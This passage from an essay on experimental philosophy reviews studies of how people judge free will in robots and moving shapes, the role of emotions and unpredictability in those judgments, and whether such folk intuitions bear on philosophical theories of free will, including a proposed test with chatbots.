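| Nahmias and colleagues | Conscious or unconscious robots | About 0.3 apart out of 7 | 57% |

The last column uses the formula given earlier, which makes it possible to compare scales of different lengths.

Nahmias and colleagues also estimated how the description affected ratings of free will. Suppose that calling the robots conscious raises readers' ratings of some capacity by a points. Suppose also that, among readers of the same description who rate the other capacities equally, each extra point for this capacity goes with b extra points for free will. The capacity then accounts for a × b points of the effect:

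- emotions such as guilt, pride and regret: 0.40 × 0.37 ≈ 0.15
- basic emotions such as fear and happiness: 0.59 × 0.19 ≈ 0.11
- sensations such as hearing music or smelling food: 0.91 × 0.04 ≈ 0.04

Together these account for almost all of the 0.31-point difference. Most of it comes from the emotions, and the contribution of sensations was not statistically significant. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that people think a free agent must be able to care about what it does, so a robot that can smell coffee but can't regret anything has nothing at stake in its choices. They connect this with the philosopher Peter Strawson's view that responsibility rests on feelings such as resentment, gratitude and guilt.

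This calculation can't show that emotions come first in people's reasoning, because readers rated emotions and free will in the same questionnaire. Someone who had already decided that the robots were free might have been more willing to believe they could feel guilty.

### How both patterns can hold

The results are compatible because the researchers gave people different information. Ebert and Wegner's viewers knew nothing about the alien's mind and had to judge from its movements. Shepherd told his readers whether Sal was conscious, so they did not need to look for clues in his behaviour.

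People may treat unpredictability as a clue to the kind of mind they think freedom requires. Ebert and Wegner's data give this idea some support. In both triangle experiments, viewers more readily agreed that the shuffling alien was consciously deciding how to act. When the alien moved along a path, they also rated it as more conscious (3.47 versus 2.95), but without the path this difference was not significant. Researchers could test the idea directly by showing people a shuffling or a repeating robot and telling some of them that it feels nothing. If unpredictability matters only as a clue to consciousness, the people told this should see the shuffling robot as no freer than the repeating one.

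Shevlin (2025) reports in *Behaviourism's Revenge* that people increasingly attribute minds to AI systems, sometimes playfully and sometimes sincerely. A chatbot that words its answer differently each time shows users the sort of variation that made the triangles seem free, even if the variation comes from a random draw or a rounding error. A researcher could test this by giving two groups the same model at different temperatures and asking each group how freely it chose its words. Ebert and Wegner's results suggest that people would rate the model as freer at the higher temperature. But conversations offer many other clues to a mind, so the effect could be smaller than with triangles.

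### Whether such judgments are evidence about free will

Shepherd gives two reasons for philosophers to take ordinary people's judgments seriously. First, philosophers often support their theories by appealing to intuitions they say most people share, so it matters whether people do share them. Second, free will is part of how people understand themselves and decide whom to praise and blame, so a theory that ignored what they mean by it would be about something else. Philosophers continue to build on such research. In January 2026, The Experimental Philosophy Blog announced *Indirect Freedom*, a book by Andrew James Latham that defends a new form of compatibilism and takes account of experimental philosophy and neuroscience.

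The main reason for caution is that people can be wrong about what is free. Ebert and Wegner's participants felt freer when a computer picked their letters at random, though they were not freer on any serious theory of free will. A libertarian therefore can't support her view by pointing out that unpredictable behaviour looks free.

But a feature can lead people to apply a word without being part of what the word means. Prospectors have often mistaken pyrite for gold because it glitters. They had the ordinary concept of gold, and most would have changed their minds after testing the metal. Similarly, viewers might withdraw their ratings if they learned that a shuffle had moved the triangle. Randomness would then be only a clue to freedom, whereas if viewers kept their ratings, it might be part of what they mean by the word.

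People's judgments are therefore better evidence of what they mean when they know the relevant facts, which favours Shepherd's method over watching triangles. But these judgments can be biased too. In another of Shepherd's experiments, readers were given one of two versions of a story about a man called Jim. In both versions, Jim has no conscious control of his left hand, and the hand punches somebody. Readers told that Jim was violent and proud of it rated the statement that he had *decided* to throw the punch at 3.06 out of 6 on average, while those told that he was peaceful rated it at 2.03. Shepherd thinks that the statement is obviously false, and that wanting to blame the violent man influenced the readers' answers.

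Even unbiased and unanimous judgments would establish only what people count as free will, not whether anyone has it. A survey might show that everyone thinks a witch must have magical powers without showing that witches exist. Likewise, if people think free will requires consciousness, researchers would have to study the chatbot itself to find out whether it is conscious.

Shepherd asks philosophers either to explain the link people make between consciousness and free will or to justify dropping it. List takes the second option, with an account of free will that does not require consciousness. He could accept every result from the robot studies and still argue that his conditions explain behaviour better. He would then be proposing that people change their concept of free will, and a survey of what they think now could not refute that proposal.
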